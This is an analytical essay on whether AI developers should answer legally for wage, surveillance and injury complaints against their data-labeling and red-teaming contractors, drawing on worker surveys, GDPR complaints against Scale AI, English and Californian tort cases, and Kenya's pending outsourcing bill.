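# AI developers' responsibility for misconduct by their data, labeling and red-teaming contractors

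## How AI data work is outsourced and what contractors are accused of

AI developers, the companies that build models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, depend on a great deal of human labor. People write sample answers, rank chatbot replies, label images, transcribe speech and sort violent or sexual text so that a model can learn to avoid it. Researchers call this data work. Developers seldom employ the people who do it and instead buy the work from contractors, either outsourcing firms with offices and staff or online platforms that hand out tasks to people at home. Developers can also hire contractors for scraping (automatically copying text, images and other material from websites) and red-teaming (deliberately probing a model for harmful behavior or weaknesses).

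Contractors that do data work for AI developers face accusations of underpaying and spying on their workers, taking data without permission, and harming people who have nothing to do with AI. Some people think only the contractor should be liable for this. Others would hold the developer liable, either only when it was at fault or regardless of fault, and still others would require developers to check their suppliers in advance. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing how the work passes from one company to the next, who sets its terms, and what exactly the contractors are accused of doing.

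### From the developer to the worker

Microsoft runs its own platform, the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), for small tasks such as judging whether a search result fits a query, but workers do not sign up with Microsoft. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), written for DiPLab, a Paris-based research group on digital labor, describes the arrangement. A worker in Cairo registers with a vendor such as Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, which handles the account, the pay and any questions, and then does the tasks on UHRS. One respondent said that UHRS transfers the money to Clickworker, which keeps it for 39 days and then sends it to PayPal, and that it reaches the respondent's card only at the start of the following month. Across all the platforms in the survey, 120 respondents used unofficial middlemen in the United Arab Emirates to get their money into Egypt.

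Those respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the study's figure for the average hourly wage in Egypt, $1.01. Their platform income was about $59 a month, well under half the minimum wage, for about 12 hours of work a week. Pay that seems shockingly low by Californian standards may therefore be ordinary in Egypt, which matters when judging accusations of underpayment.

Some AI data workers are employed by outsourcing firms and work in their offices. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a Kenyan woman, given the pseudonym Grace, who trained AI systems for Meta as an employee of Sama, a San Francisco firm with offices in Nairobi. Her shift ran from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and she began it by checking in with a biometric scan and switching on Sama's attendance software. Meta's own tracking system also recorded her productivity and bathroom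 breaks. "Everything was on their software, everything was on their apps," she told Arends, and Sama's role was to keep track of the time. This is one worker's account, and neither Meta nor Sama responded to the request for comment. If it is accurate, Sama was her formal employer, while Meta supplied the tools and much of the supervision.

Developers choose between open platforms and outsourcing firms partly according to the work they need done. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, studied data work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela, with comparison countries around each, through more than 3,600 questionnaires and over 350 interviews. Open platforms suit large volumes and sudden peaks in demand. A classic example is ImageNet, the picture collection behind the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, which used Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to find and pay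 the more than 50,000 people who labeled its 14 million images. Firms suit confidential material and work that needs training or discussion, and they offer workers more stability. The two forms now overlap, since Clickworker and Appen began as self-service marketplaces and now also hire, train and supervise teams for particular projects. Tubaro and colleagues expect poor pay under either form, and argue that in both the developer imposes standards and priorities but leaves wages to someone else.

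Some outsourcing chains involve more companies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes the chain that supplies people to rate answers for Google's AI products. Google buys the work from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others from at least seven staffing firms, which puts two companies between those raters and Google. The Nation (2025) reported that these raters earned about a third less than their coworkers, because the staffing firms kept part of the money.

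Scraping can be outsourced in the same way. A developer that wants text or pictures can copy them itself or order a dataset from a firm whose software visits websites and saves what it finds. The developer specifies the product, but may leave the firm to choose the sites and the methods, including whether to get around a login page or ignore a notice that forbids copying. Scraping needs few workers, and the people with grievances are authors, website owners or people in photographs.

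Some red-teaming resembles labeling. AWU-CWA and TechEquity list red-teaming among the duties of data workers, who send a model provocative prompts to bring out biased, false or toxic replies. Like labelers, these testers risk spending hours with disturbing material. Other red-teaming involves accessing computer systems, and disputes about it, like those about scraping, mainly concern harm to third parties.

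### Who supplies whom

Nobody outside the industry has a full list of these contractors. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva tried to reconstruct the list for SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinational companies, using media reports, trade union statements and companies' own publications. Silva's map, published in March 2026, covers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which together use at least 30 contractors. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, though much of the labor takes place in poorer countries.

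Silva says the map is probably incomplete, and parts of it may be out of date. The press tends to report on a contract when it becomes controversial and may not report when it ends. Scale AI, a San Francisco data-labeling company on the map, did not confirm to SOMO that it works for Amazon. Amazon's lead over Google and Microsoft could reflect press coverage as much as how much data work it buys.

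In a sample of 30 contractors, Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for 48 supplier relationships, so many of the contractors must serve two or three of them. Several developers' products can therefore rely on work done under bad conditions at the same contractor, and each developer may be only a minor customer there.

It is harder to say how bad the conditions are. Fairwork, a project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB research center in Berlin, rates labor platforms on pay, contracts and similar matters, using interviews with workers and managers. It had assessed four of the 30 contractors, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' freedom of association. Scale told SOMO that Fairwork's evaluation "remains overly subjective in key areas" and that its safeguards keep earnings at or above local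 minimum wages. Appen said it had since introduced rates that give every contributor at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Amazon pointed to its supply chain standards, which require all suppliers to provide safe conditions and respectful treatment. These four ratings are the only systematic ones Silva found for firms on the list, and they are too few to characterize the other 26.

Silva's more important finding for the question of responsibility is that a single client sometimes accounts for between 14 and 48 percent of a contractor's revenue. A contractor that would lose almost half its income can hardly refuse a lower price or a tighter deadline, though one with 14 percent at stake has some room to argue. The developer usually has other suppliers to turn to.

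Appen falls in the middle of the range, with about 30 percent of its revenue coming from Google until Google ended the contract in 2024. Appen then cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees, and nobody has counted the self-employed contributors who lost work. Google told the *Guardian* that it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. A year before the contract ended, American raters on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Silva describes the two events together, but their order does not establish that Google ended the contract because of the raise.

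In June 2025 Meta, a Scale customer, bought 49 percent of the company in a deal worth $14.8 billion, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). Google, Meta's competitor, quickly announced that it would stop using Scale, reportedly to keep its plans and data from Meta. Google had reportedly paid Scale about $150 million a year, around 20 percent of Scale's income. A month after the deal, Scale announced cuts affecting 200 full-time employees and 500 subcontractors.

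Silva argues that a developer that invests in and shapes its suppliers can no longer plausibly disclaim responsibility for their working conditions. Scale replied that it "remains an independent company" and that no evidence links the investment to workers' earnings or opportunities. Ownership alone would not ordinarily make Meta liable for Scale's wrongs, because shareholders usually risk only the money they invest. But a 49 percent stake could give Meta more knowledge of how Scale treats its workers and more power to change it, and both may matter if a court considers whether Meta was careless.

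### Tort, negligence and other people's wrongs

That last question is a matter of tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation, whereas the state prosecutes crimes. To prove negligence, the most common tort, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that the defendant failed to take it, and that this failure caused the harm. Suppose a firm has a worker label descriptions of child abuse for months without warning, breaks or counseling, and the worker develops post-traumatic stress disorder. The worker would argue that a careful firm would have provided those protections and that they would have prevented the illness or made it milder. Causation is often the hardest part to prove, because the firm can reply that the material would have caused the same injury even with those protections.

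Vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong because of the defendant's relationship with that person, usually as their employer. It applies even if the defendant was not careless. If a supervisor at an outsourcing firm carelessly injures a worker in the course of the job, the firm is liable even if its directors hired the supervisor with care and gave sensible instructions. The common justifications are that the employer directs the work, profits from it and is better able to insure against accidents.

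By contrast, courts in the United States, England and other countries with related legal systems start from the rule that a client is not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor. An independent contractor is someone who agrees to deliver a result and decides how to achieve it. For example, a homeowner who hires a roofing company is not normally liable if a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by. In the Nairobi example, Sama is the roofing company and Meta the homeowner. The comparison is weaker if, as Grace says, Meta supplied the workers' tools and recorded their bathroom breaks, because homeowners rarely control a roofer's work that way.

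People in the industry also use "independent contractor" to mean a self-employed worker, as Scale does for the people who do tasks on its platforms. Sama's status as an independent contractor helps protect Meta from claims over Sama's wrongs, while a platform worker's status frees the platform from an employer's duties. In the United States, these workers receive a 1099 tax form, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity point out that they have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or workers' compensation insurance and lack protection under discrimination law. A worker can dispute this status in court by showing that the platform runs the job as an employer would.

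Tort law covers only some of the alleged misconduct. Claims for unpaid wages usually fall under employment statutes, complaints about surveillance under data protection law, and claims about copied books under copyright law. Each of these laws has its own rule about who must comply, so a developer might not be liable for a contractor's negligence but still be liable for how the same contractor handles personal data. When data workers have gone to court, as Kenyan workers did against Meta, developers have first argued that the vendor was the employer.

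### Who complains, and of what

Authors, website owners and people who appear in photographs or recordings complain that somebody took their work or data without permission. A contractor may have taken it, but the contractor's conduct is not always easy to separate from the developer's. In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Meta's camera glasses captured intimate footage and that Meta was not very open about how it stores and uses it. The contractor Sama supplied some of the people who trained the AI in those glasses, but the accusation is mostly about Meta's own product.

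Other victims have no connection with the data. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London found that workers on Toloka, a Russian gig platform, had unwittingly trained facial recognition tools that helped the authorities detain activists in Moscow. An activist who wanted compensation would have to decide whether to seek it from the police, the software maker, the platform or the scattered workers who had labeled the faces.

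Most of the detailed complaints come from workers. Silva collects press reports that people in the Philippines who labeled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale said they were paid less than the legal minimum, that American raters at GlobalLogic lost their jobs after they raised concerns about pay and conditions, and that one platform required workers to give up the right to sue as a group. Such reports differ a good deal in how much they prove. Three of the best-known examples are a magazine investigation, a union survey and a set of formal complaints to regulators.

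In 2023 *TIME* reported that workers in Kenya had typically earned less than $2 an hour for removing offensive content from text that OpenAI would use in ChatGPT. Sama employed the workers, according to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the story. The case became the standard example of cheap labor behind a famous product, but a press investigation does not establish liability. One would need the Kenyan minimum wage for the job to show that the pay was unlawful. Showing that OpenAI was at fault would also depend on what it paid Sama, what it knew about wages and what else it controlled.

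Pay does not seem to have risen much since. Grace, who worked for the same firm on Meta's projects until April 2026, told Arends that she earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month before tax, which works out to roughly $1.30 an hour for five eight-hour shifts a week. The comparison is imprecise because her case and the earlier one involve different clients and possibly different jobs.

Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers, who worked for 28 vendors, and interviewed 15 of them at length. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released the results on September 30. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and had a median of 29 paid hours a week, from which the organizations calculate an annual income of $22,620. This figure is better treated as an illustration, because it assumes 52 weeks of work and the product of two medians is not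 itself a median. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Only 23 percent had health insurance from their employer, and 87 percent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

The findings on waiting time are the most directly relevant to underpayment. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.75 an hour instead of $15. Whether an employer can lawfully leave employees' waiting time unpaid tends to depend on how free they are to do something else while they wait. Self-employed workers usually have no claim, because minimum wage law does not cover them.

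The percentages may not be reliable. The organizers tested the questionnaire on union members and then distributed it through social media and workers' own networks, so people with grievances had more reason to fill it in. The form, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, lists supporting worker organizations as one purpose of the study. The report also gives the share of self-employed respondents as 23 percent in one place and 19 percent in another.

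The answers describe 160 people and cannot be generalized to a workforce that the organizations themselves put at likely tens of thousands. The survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting and poor training occur at American vendors, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are. Unexpectedly, self-employed respondents had a median rate of $20.50 an hour, close to the $21 for full-time employees and well above the $14.60 for part-time employees. Many respondents said they wanted to keep the job on better terms. They valued remote work and flexible hours, particularly those with illnesses, disabilities or people to care for.

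The survey is not a legal claim, so no vendor has to answer it. Scale and Appen are among the respondents' vendors, so their replies to SOMO come closest to an answer. Neither reply specifically addresses unpaid waiting.

The complaints to regulators are the most recent and most formal of the three. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb announced on October 27, 2026, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), that it had filed five complaints against Scale, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. They concern Outlier, a Scale platform that pays people by the task to write prompts and rank answers. Outlier recruits openly, and AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* begins with a man in Brighton who found it through an online advertisement while looking for extra money before a PhD.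 According to noyb, Outlier has more than 900,000 such workers, though this figure counts everyone on the platform, not only people shown to be under surveillance.

Each complaint is on behalf of one worker and rests on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Normally one national authority takes the lead against a company that operates across the EU. Rijo explains that Scale has no main establishment there, so each worker complained to the authority at home. The complaints have three parts:

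- **Tracking.** noyb alleges that advertising and analytics tools from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran on the site while people worked. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) gives the details. One Dutch worker's network traffic on May 22, 2026 included connections to seven such services. In the French complaint noyb alleges that a tool from the company Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input.
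- **Identity checks.** Workers had to submit identity documents and video of their faces to the verification firm Persona, repeatedly and, noyb alleges, without explanation.
- **Access to data.** Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says that none got an answer.

Scale rejected the allegations on October 28 as "unfounded and inaccurate." It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people correctly. It also said that contributors on some projects switch on a separate tool that records time and screen activity. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* gives the fraud argument some support. It describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, with advertisements that show an Outlier dashboard.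 Checking faces is one way to find out whether the person working is the person who registered, but it is less clear why catching fraud would require sending data to an advertising network.

Scale's own documents seem to weaken the argument that workers consent to monitoring. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) compares these documents with the company's public reply. In its August 2026 notice on screen monitoring, Scale states that its legal ground for using the tool under the GDPR is "legitimate interests," not consent. This ground requires a company to weigh its needs against the rights of the people it monitors. Workers may refuse, but then they cannot do paid sessions on projects that require monitoring. The tool takes a picture of the screen about once a minute, and an automated detection can lead Scale to suspend an account or withhold pay. The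 notice covers only this tool, so it does not show what legal ground Scale would claim for the web trackers or the face checks.

The three parts of the case differ in how easy they are to prove. Records should show whether Scale answered four requests for data, and the GDPR normally allows a company one month to respond. The dispute over face checks is mainly about whether the law permits them, since Outlier's privacy policy acknowledges that Scale may collect selfies and facial measurements. The tracking claims rest on technical analysis by noyb and its partners. One partner, DiPLab, found that the recorded activity could be turned back into a video of a whole work session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarizes the Reuters report. This finding is serious if it holds, but it comes from one side of the case,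 and a regulator would want to repeat the test.

The same research touches on whether these workers are really self-employed. Scale told SOMO that workers on Remotasks, another of its platforms, "choose when and how much they work." Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab for two years, told Reuters, "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available." His interviewees described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Such bonuses do not by themselves make someone an employee, because they encourage work without requiring it, but a court that looked past the wording of the contract would consider them.

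As of November 3, 2026, a week after the filing, no regulator had found that Scale did anything wrong. noyb wants the authorities to investigate and consider fines. In its announcement, noyb lists Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale's customers, although Google had said in 2025 that it was leaving. But all five complaints are against only Scale AI, Inc. of San Francisco. noyb seeks nothing in them from the developers that buy Scale's work, or from Meta, which owns 49 percent of the company.

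## The view that the contractor alone should answer

noyb's five complaints are against Scale only, and anyone who thinks that the contractor alone should answer would want them to stay that way. On this view, the company that hires the workers and chooses the monitoring software should pay for what goes wrong, and a developer that buys the finished work should not. Courts in many countries already start from a milder version of this idea, and a bill before Kenya's parliament may push the law further towards it.

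### Why clients do not usually answer for contractors

Under the independent-contractor rule, a homeowner does not pay when a roofer drops a tile on someone. The most familiar reason is that the roofer controls the work. A developer in California cannot easily see whether a supervisor in Nairobi lets a worker take a break after a violent video, but the supervisor's employer can. If that employer has to pay for the worker's illness, it has a reason to allow the break. A developer that had to pay would need to find out what was happening and send people to change it, which would mean running the business it had hired someone else to run.

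The contractor can also build the risk into its price. Suppose a contractor with 1,000 full-time labelers expects 20 of them a year to develop an illness that costs $10,000 each in treatment and compensation. That comes to $200,000 a year, or about 10 cents per hour of work. The contractor can add this to what it charges clients and use the money to buy insurance, so the developer bears the cost without being sued. If the law made the developer liable as well, the developer would probably demand a clause obliging the contractor to repay it. The contractor would then cover the claims as before, and both companies would have higher legal bills.

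Finally, the contractor is a separate business with its own staff and customers. It keeps the profit when a job goes well, so it seems fair that it should take the losses. Many contractors also serve several developers. If someone labels violent images for Amazon on Monday and for Google on Tuesday and then falls ill, a court that held the developers responsible would have to divide the blame between them. Suing the employer avoids that problem and gives the worker one obvious defendant.

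The rule that clients are not liable for a contractor's wrongs has exceptions, and it does not stop a worker from suing a developer for the developer's own carelessness. Making the contractor *alone* answer would rule out that claim too, so the usual reasons for the rule do not fully justify this view.

### Where a court draws the line

The rule is harder to apply when a contractor resembles an employee. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court held a Catholic teaching order vicariously liable for abuse by its brothers, who had no employment contracts, because its relationship with them was "akin to employment." Claimants then tried to extend this reasoning to other relationships.

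*Barclays Bank v Various Claimants*, which the same court decided in April 2020, concerned Gordon Bates, a Newcastle doctor who examined job applicants for the bank from 1968 until about 1984. Barclays chose him, arranged the appointments and supplied the report form. Bates saw the applicants alone in a consulting room at his home, and 126 of them, many of whom had been teenagers at the time, later alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. He died in 2009 and his estate had gone to his heirs, so the claimants sued the bank.

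The claimants won in the High Court and the Court of Appeal, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the result. Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, asked whether Bates was carrying on business on his own account or was in a relationship akin to employment with Barclays. The lower courts had worked through five factors from earlier cases, including how far the bank controlled the doctor and whether the examinations were part of its business. Hale thought these factors could help in doubtful cases, but a court did not need them when someone was clearly running an independent business, as Bates was. Barclays paid him a fee for each report and no retainer, he could refuse an examination, and the bank was only one of his practice's clients.

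A developer could rely on this decision. Barclays decided who saw Bates and what his report had to cover, and it used the results to choose its staff, yet none of that made it vicariously liable. Sama looks at least as independent as Bates. It has its own offices and employees, and besides its work for Meta it has labeled data for Microsoft, Google and Walmart, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*.

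But Barclays did not watch Bates at work, whereas Grace, the worker in Nairobi, said Meta's own software tracked Sama's staff. A contractor that gets almost half its revenue from one client is also less free to refuse work than a doctor with his own patients. The court considered only vicarious liability, not whether the bank had itself been careless in sending teenagers alone to see a doctor. The decision does not bind courts in Kenya or the United States, though Kenyan judges often consider English cases.

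### What the developers argue

In public, developers tend to make the simpler argument that another company employs the workers. When *Wired* reported in September 2025 that more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products had lost their jobs, Google replied that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed them and were responsible for their working conditions. Google added that it audits suppliers against a code of conduct, which suggests it accepts some role in checking them.

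Meta has argued in the Kenyan lawsuits that Sama, not Meta, employed the people who reviewed Facebook posts, and that Kenyan courts have no jurisdiction over it because it is a foreign company. The second argument has little to do with contractors, since a foreign company could make it against its own employees too. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and allowed more than 180 content moderators to proceed against Meta. The court did not decide whether Meta owed them anything.

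Scale's position is more complicated because it is a contractor. Scale says it "remains an independent company", which helps Meta, its part-owner. It also says that Remotasks workers choose their own hours, which helps Scale because it suggests that they are self-employed. If a court accepted both claims, an underpaid worker would have no employer to sue. The view that the contractor alone should answer assumes that the contractor has an employer's duties, so it works much better for Sama's employees than for people on platforms.

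### The client's price and deadline

The main objection to holding only the contractor responsible is that the developer often sets the price and the deadline. Suppose the developer offers $4 for each hour of labeling and wants a million images labeled in three weeks. The contractor formally decides on wages, breaks and counseling, but it has to fund them from the $4 an hour and still meet the deadline. If it asks for $5, the developer can hire another contractor. The contractor therefore has less control over the work than it appears to, and less still if the developer also supplies the software and times the workers.

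This is a strong objection where it applies, but the client is not always the cause of low pay. TechCabal reports that three Sama employees said they earned $2 an hour when the firm's business partners had proposed $12. Some of the difference would have gone on offices, managers and taxes, but if the figures are right, Sama could probably have paid more. Every customer also sets a price in some sense, and a homeowner who hires the cheapest roofer does not thereby become liable if a tile falls on someone. A low price by itself seems a poor ground for liability, but it becomes a better one if the developer knew that nobody could do the job lawfully at that price, or if the developer also managed the workers' shifts.

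The argument about pricing the risk has a related weakness, because it depends on the contractor charging the extra 10 cents. If developers compare bids on cost and do not ask about counseling, a contractor that leaves it out can underbid one that provides it. The contractor will lose money by this only if injured workers sue and it has the money to pay them. Insurance does little about underpayment, since insurers seldom cover wages an employer chose not to pay.

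The point about separate businesses is the easiest to answer. A contractor can have many clients and still do one client's work on that client's software and under its supervision. Dividing the blame among clients is awkward but possible, and courts already do something similar when a worker has breathed asbestos at several workplaces.

### Kenya's outsourcing bill

Kenya has had two bills called the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024, and people have confused them. President William Ruto signed one on December 11, 2024, according to *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) by Mzalendo, a site that tracks the Kenyan parliament. The act took effect on December 27. EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025) lists six of the laws the act amended, which cover matters such as banking, product standards and special economic zones and do not include the Employment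 Act.

The outsourcing provisions are in the other bill, Senate Bill 51, which Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot introduced. A second Mzalendo page with the same title (2024) shows that the bill passed its third reading in the Senate on August 7, 2025, but shows no presidential assent. *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (Nation, 2025), a Kenyan newspaper article, at one point describes the bill as "passed into law" on that date, but only the Senate had passed it. The National Assembly began its second reading on June 30, 2026. The bill was still at that stage, and so not yet law, on July 8, and debate was due to resume when the house reconvened on July 28, according to *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026).

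Clause 11 would add a section 5A to the Employment Act for employers that run outsourcing companies or provide IT-enabled services. They would have to make sure workers have the tools they need, even if someone else owns the tools. They would also have to answer any claim a worker brings over the employment contract, and could not argue in their defense that another company benefited from the work.

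So far this is good for workers, because Sama could no longer answer a claim for unpaid wages by saying Meta was responsible. Section 5A does not expressly protect the client, and the bill does not forbid a worker to sue both companies. Wanjiku (2025), in *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law*, reports that a group of tech workers objected that the bill places liability "solely" on outsourcing firms, but neither that word nor any equivalent is in the text.

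The workers direct this objection at clause 10, which defines an employer as a person who "has entered into a contract of service to employ any individual." For Sama's staff, that would normally mean Sama. Yet the clause would give developers little new protection, because the existing Act defines an employer in almost the same words. The main change is to add that the employment may be remote or on site. The bill also does not change the definition of a contract of service, which can be oral or implied. A worker could still argue that Meta's supervision created an implied contract with Meta, or that Sama signed the contract as Meta's agent.

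Any protection for the client would have to be implied from section 5A. A judge might reason that because parliament named one company as responsible for workers' claims, it meant to leave out the others. The provision about tools could support this reading. Workers cite a client's ownership of the tools as evidence that the client is really their employer, but under section 5A the outsourcing firm has the same duties whoever owns them. The bill also defines outsourcing as a transfer of activities and "decision rights" to a service provider, which suggests that the provider is in charge. But a worker could argue that if Meta kept those rights, the arrangement was not outsourcing under the bill's definition.

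Under this wording, the client can probably still be sued. Making one party responsible does not ordinarily release another, and section 5A covers only claims about the contract of service. A negligence claim against Meta for psychiatric injury does not obviously fall under it, and a claim by an outsider certainly does not. Adding a sentence that preserves claims against clients would remove the doubt. The Senate may have changed the wording, which dates from November 2024, but members of the National Assembly described the new definitions in similar terms in June 2026.

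### What the bill is for

Cheruiyot defended the bill on X in late 2024, writing that it would amend laws "the industry is asking us to review to make us more attractive for investment," the news site Kenyans.co.ke reported. The outsourcing clause came from the trade ministry on behalf of outsourcing firms, which Cheruiyot said employ thousands of Kenyans and could employ millions. The senator also argued that workers would keep their protection, because their agreement is with the outsourcing firm and Kenyan law governs any dispute between them. To calm people's fears, Cheruiyot suggested tightening the draft to hold these firms to a higher standard.

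This answers the worry that workers would have nobody to sue. It does not help a worker whose complaint is about something the client decided, and a higher standard for outsourcing firms would not address the price the client pays.

Mzalendo's *Hansard Summary* (2026) records other reasons given by the bill's supporters in the National Assembly. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader, said that the existing Act required a letter of appointment and a physical place of work, and that the bill would recognize people who work from home. Recognizing remote workers may be useful, but his description of the Act was not quite right, because it already covers oral and implied contracts. Kuria Kimani, another member, said that companies hire outsourcing firms because tracking who arrives late or is due for leave is not their core business. That may fairly describe many outsourcing contracts, but it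 is hard to reconcile with Grace's account of Meta's tracking.

Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer for the workers suing Meta and Sama, said in an interview with *The EastAfrican*, quoted by Nation, that the bill "grants immunity to tech companies." That overstates what the bill does, but Mutemi has some reason to be suspicious of its purpose. At a town hall in December 2024, Ruto spoke of the trouble that lawsuits had caused Sama and announced a change in the law, "so nobody will take you to court again on any matter." *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) says that Sama had taken its problem to the president. But section 5A would make a firm like Sama easier to sue, which is the opposite of what Ruto promised. One commercial lawyer told TechCabal that such rigid liability could drive large outsourcing firms away.

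Other critics object that the bill may not cover some workers. Wycliffe Alutalala, who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement, wants clause 10 to reclassify online hires as employees. The bill's definition of an employee includes people who work remotely in an outsourcing arrangement, but section 5A applies only if there is an employer with a contract of service, and a platform can deny that it has such a contract. Mutemi agrees that the law needs updating for gig and platform work but objects that this bill gives those workers no protection.

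Some contractors are also beyond the reach of local courts. The Star's *Foreign companies without local presence to sue, be sued in Kenya* (2025) describes an online worker named Wamboi, whose lawyer said that suing her offshore employer would be impossible because it was not registered in Kenya. A separate 2025 bill would allow suits against unregistered foreign companies, and without a law like that, section 5A would be of little use to her.

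The workers tried to stop Cheruiyot's bill in the High Court. They argued that the Senate had passed it without adequate public participation, and workers' groups said the Senate had ignored four detailed memoranda they submitted in April 2025. Ichung'wah maintains that both houses consulted the public. Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the petition in June 2026 as "premature, speculative and legally unsustainable," because a bill still before parliament is not a law that anyone can challenge. He did not rule on whether section 5A protects clients. If the bill passes and the president signs it, the workers can go back to court, and Meta would have a reason to argue that the section does protect clients, as the workers fear.

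## The view that developers should answer for their own fault and control

Whatever Kenya's parliament decides about outsourcing firms, a worker can still bring a claim against Meta over its own conduct. The worker could argue that Meta picked a contractor it should have known was unsafe, managed part of the work carelessly, or controlled the workers so closely that it was really their employer. Courts already accept all three arguments in other industries. People who believe developers should answer for their own fault and control think these arguments are enough, and would not hold a developer liable if it chose a decent contractor and left it to do the job.

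### Choosing a contractor carelessly

The independent-contractor rule does not protect a client that chose its contractor carelessly. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. Under section 411, a claimant can win by showing that the work was dangerous unless done carefully, that the client did not take reasonable care to find a competent contractor, and that the contractor's incompetence caused physical harm. England has a similar rule. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), a cricket club had to compensate a volunteer who was badly injured at a fireworks show, because it had not checked whether the team it hired was competent and insured.

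For data work, the important evidence is what the developer could have found out before signing the contract. Earlier lawsuits, press reports and a bid too low to pay for counseling would all help a claimant, and public ratings might too. Fairwork (2025), whose low scores for four contractors are discussed above, has assessed Sama and Appen and says its evaluations show clients where companies fall short of basic standards. A developer that hired one of these firms after a low score would struggle to claim that it had no warning.

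However, the warning has to match the injury. A worker with post-traumatic stress disorder would need evidence that the contractor neglected its workers' mental health, and a low mark for refusing to deal with unions does not show that. Section 411 also covers only physical harm, so it is little use for unpaid wages. Some courts set extra conditions for purely psychiatric injuries.

In California, where many developers are based, a contractor's employees cannot sue the client for carelessly hiring the contractor. The state's supreme court ruled this way in *Camargo v. Tjaarda Dairy* (2001) because workers' compensation insurance already covers the employees' injuries and the client pays for it indirectly through the contract price. A claim of careless hiring is therefore more promising for outsiders, such as someone whose private photographs a contractor leaked, than for the workers who make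 most of the complaints.

### Managing the work carelessly

A client that keeps some control over how the contractor works must use that control with reasonable care. This is the retained control rule, set out in section 414 of the *Restatement*. The claimant must show that the client controlled how people did the work, used that control carelessly, and caused the injury by doing so. A general right to inspect the work, make suggestions or order it to stop is not enough, since almost every client has one.

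Only some of the instructions developers give contractors count as control. A guideline that defines nudity describes the result the developer wants. Software that plays each video at full size with sound, allows 50 seconds to judge it and lowers slow workers' scores affects how people do the work. If the developer designed that software, a worker who became ill could argue that blurred images, muted sound or a longer time limit would have made the illness less severe.

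Quotas are particularly good evidence if the worker can show who set them. Sonia Kgomo, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, wrote in the *Guardian* about ten-hour shifts and strict targets for handling time, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Hidden costs of outsourcing digital labor in tech industry exposed*. She attributed her insomnia, anxiety and migraines to the amount of material as well as its content. The targets would support a claim against Meta for careless control if Meta set them, but would mostly support a claim against Sama if Sama set them to get more work out of its staff.

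California requires more than the *Restatement* does when the injured person works for the contractor. Its supreme court explained in *Sandoval v. Qualcomm* (2021) that the client must have actually exercised its control over the work in a way that contributed to the injury. Kenyan law may be more favorable to injured workers. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, argued before the Court of Appeal that a company which assigns and supervises outsourced workers cannot escape liability when the work harms them, citing the court's 2005 decision in *C.P.C. Industrial Products v Kosgei*.

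The best-known American case of this kind is *Scola v. Facebook*. Selena Scola reviewed posts at Facebook's offices in California for about nine months from June 2017, as an employee of the staffing firm Pro Unlimited, and developed post-traumatic stress disorder. She sued Facebook in September 2018 for its own negligence. Her lawyers argued that Facebook had helped write industry guidelines for protecting people who view disturbing material, which recommended counseling and changing how images appear, but had not followed them. They used Facebook's own expertise to show what a careful company would have done.

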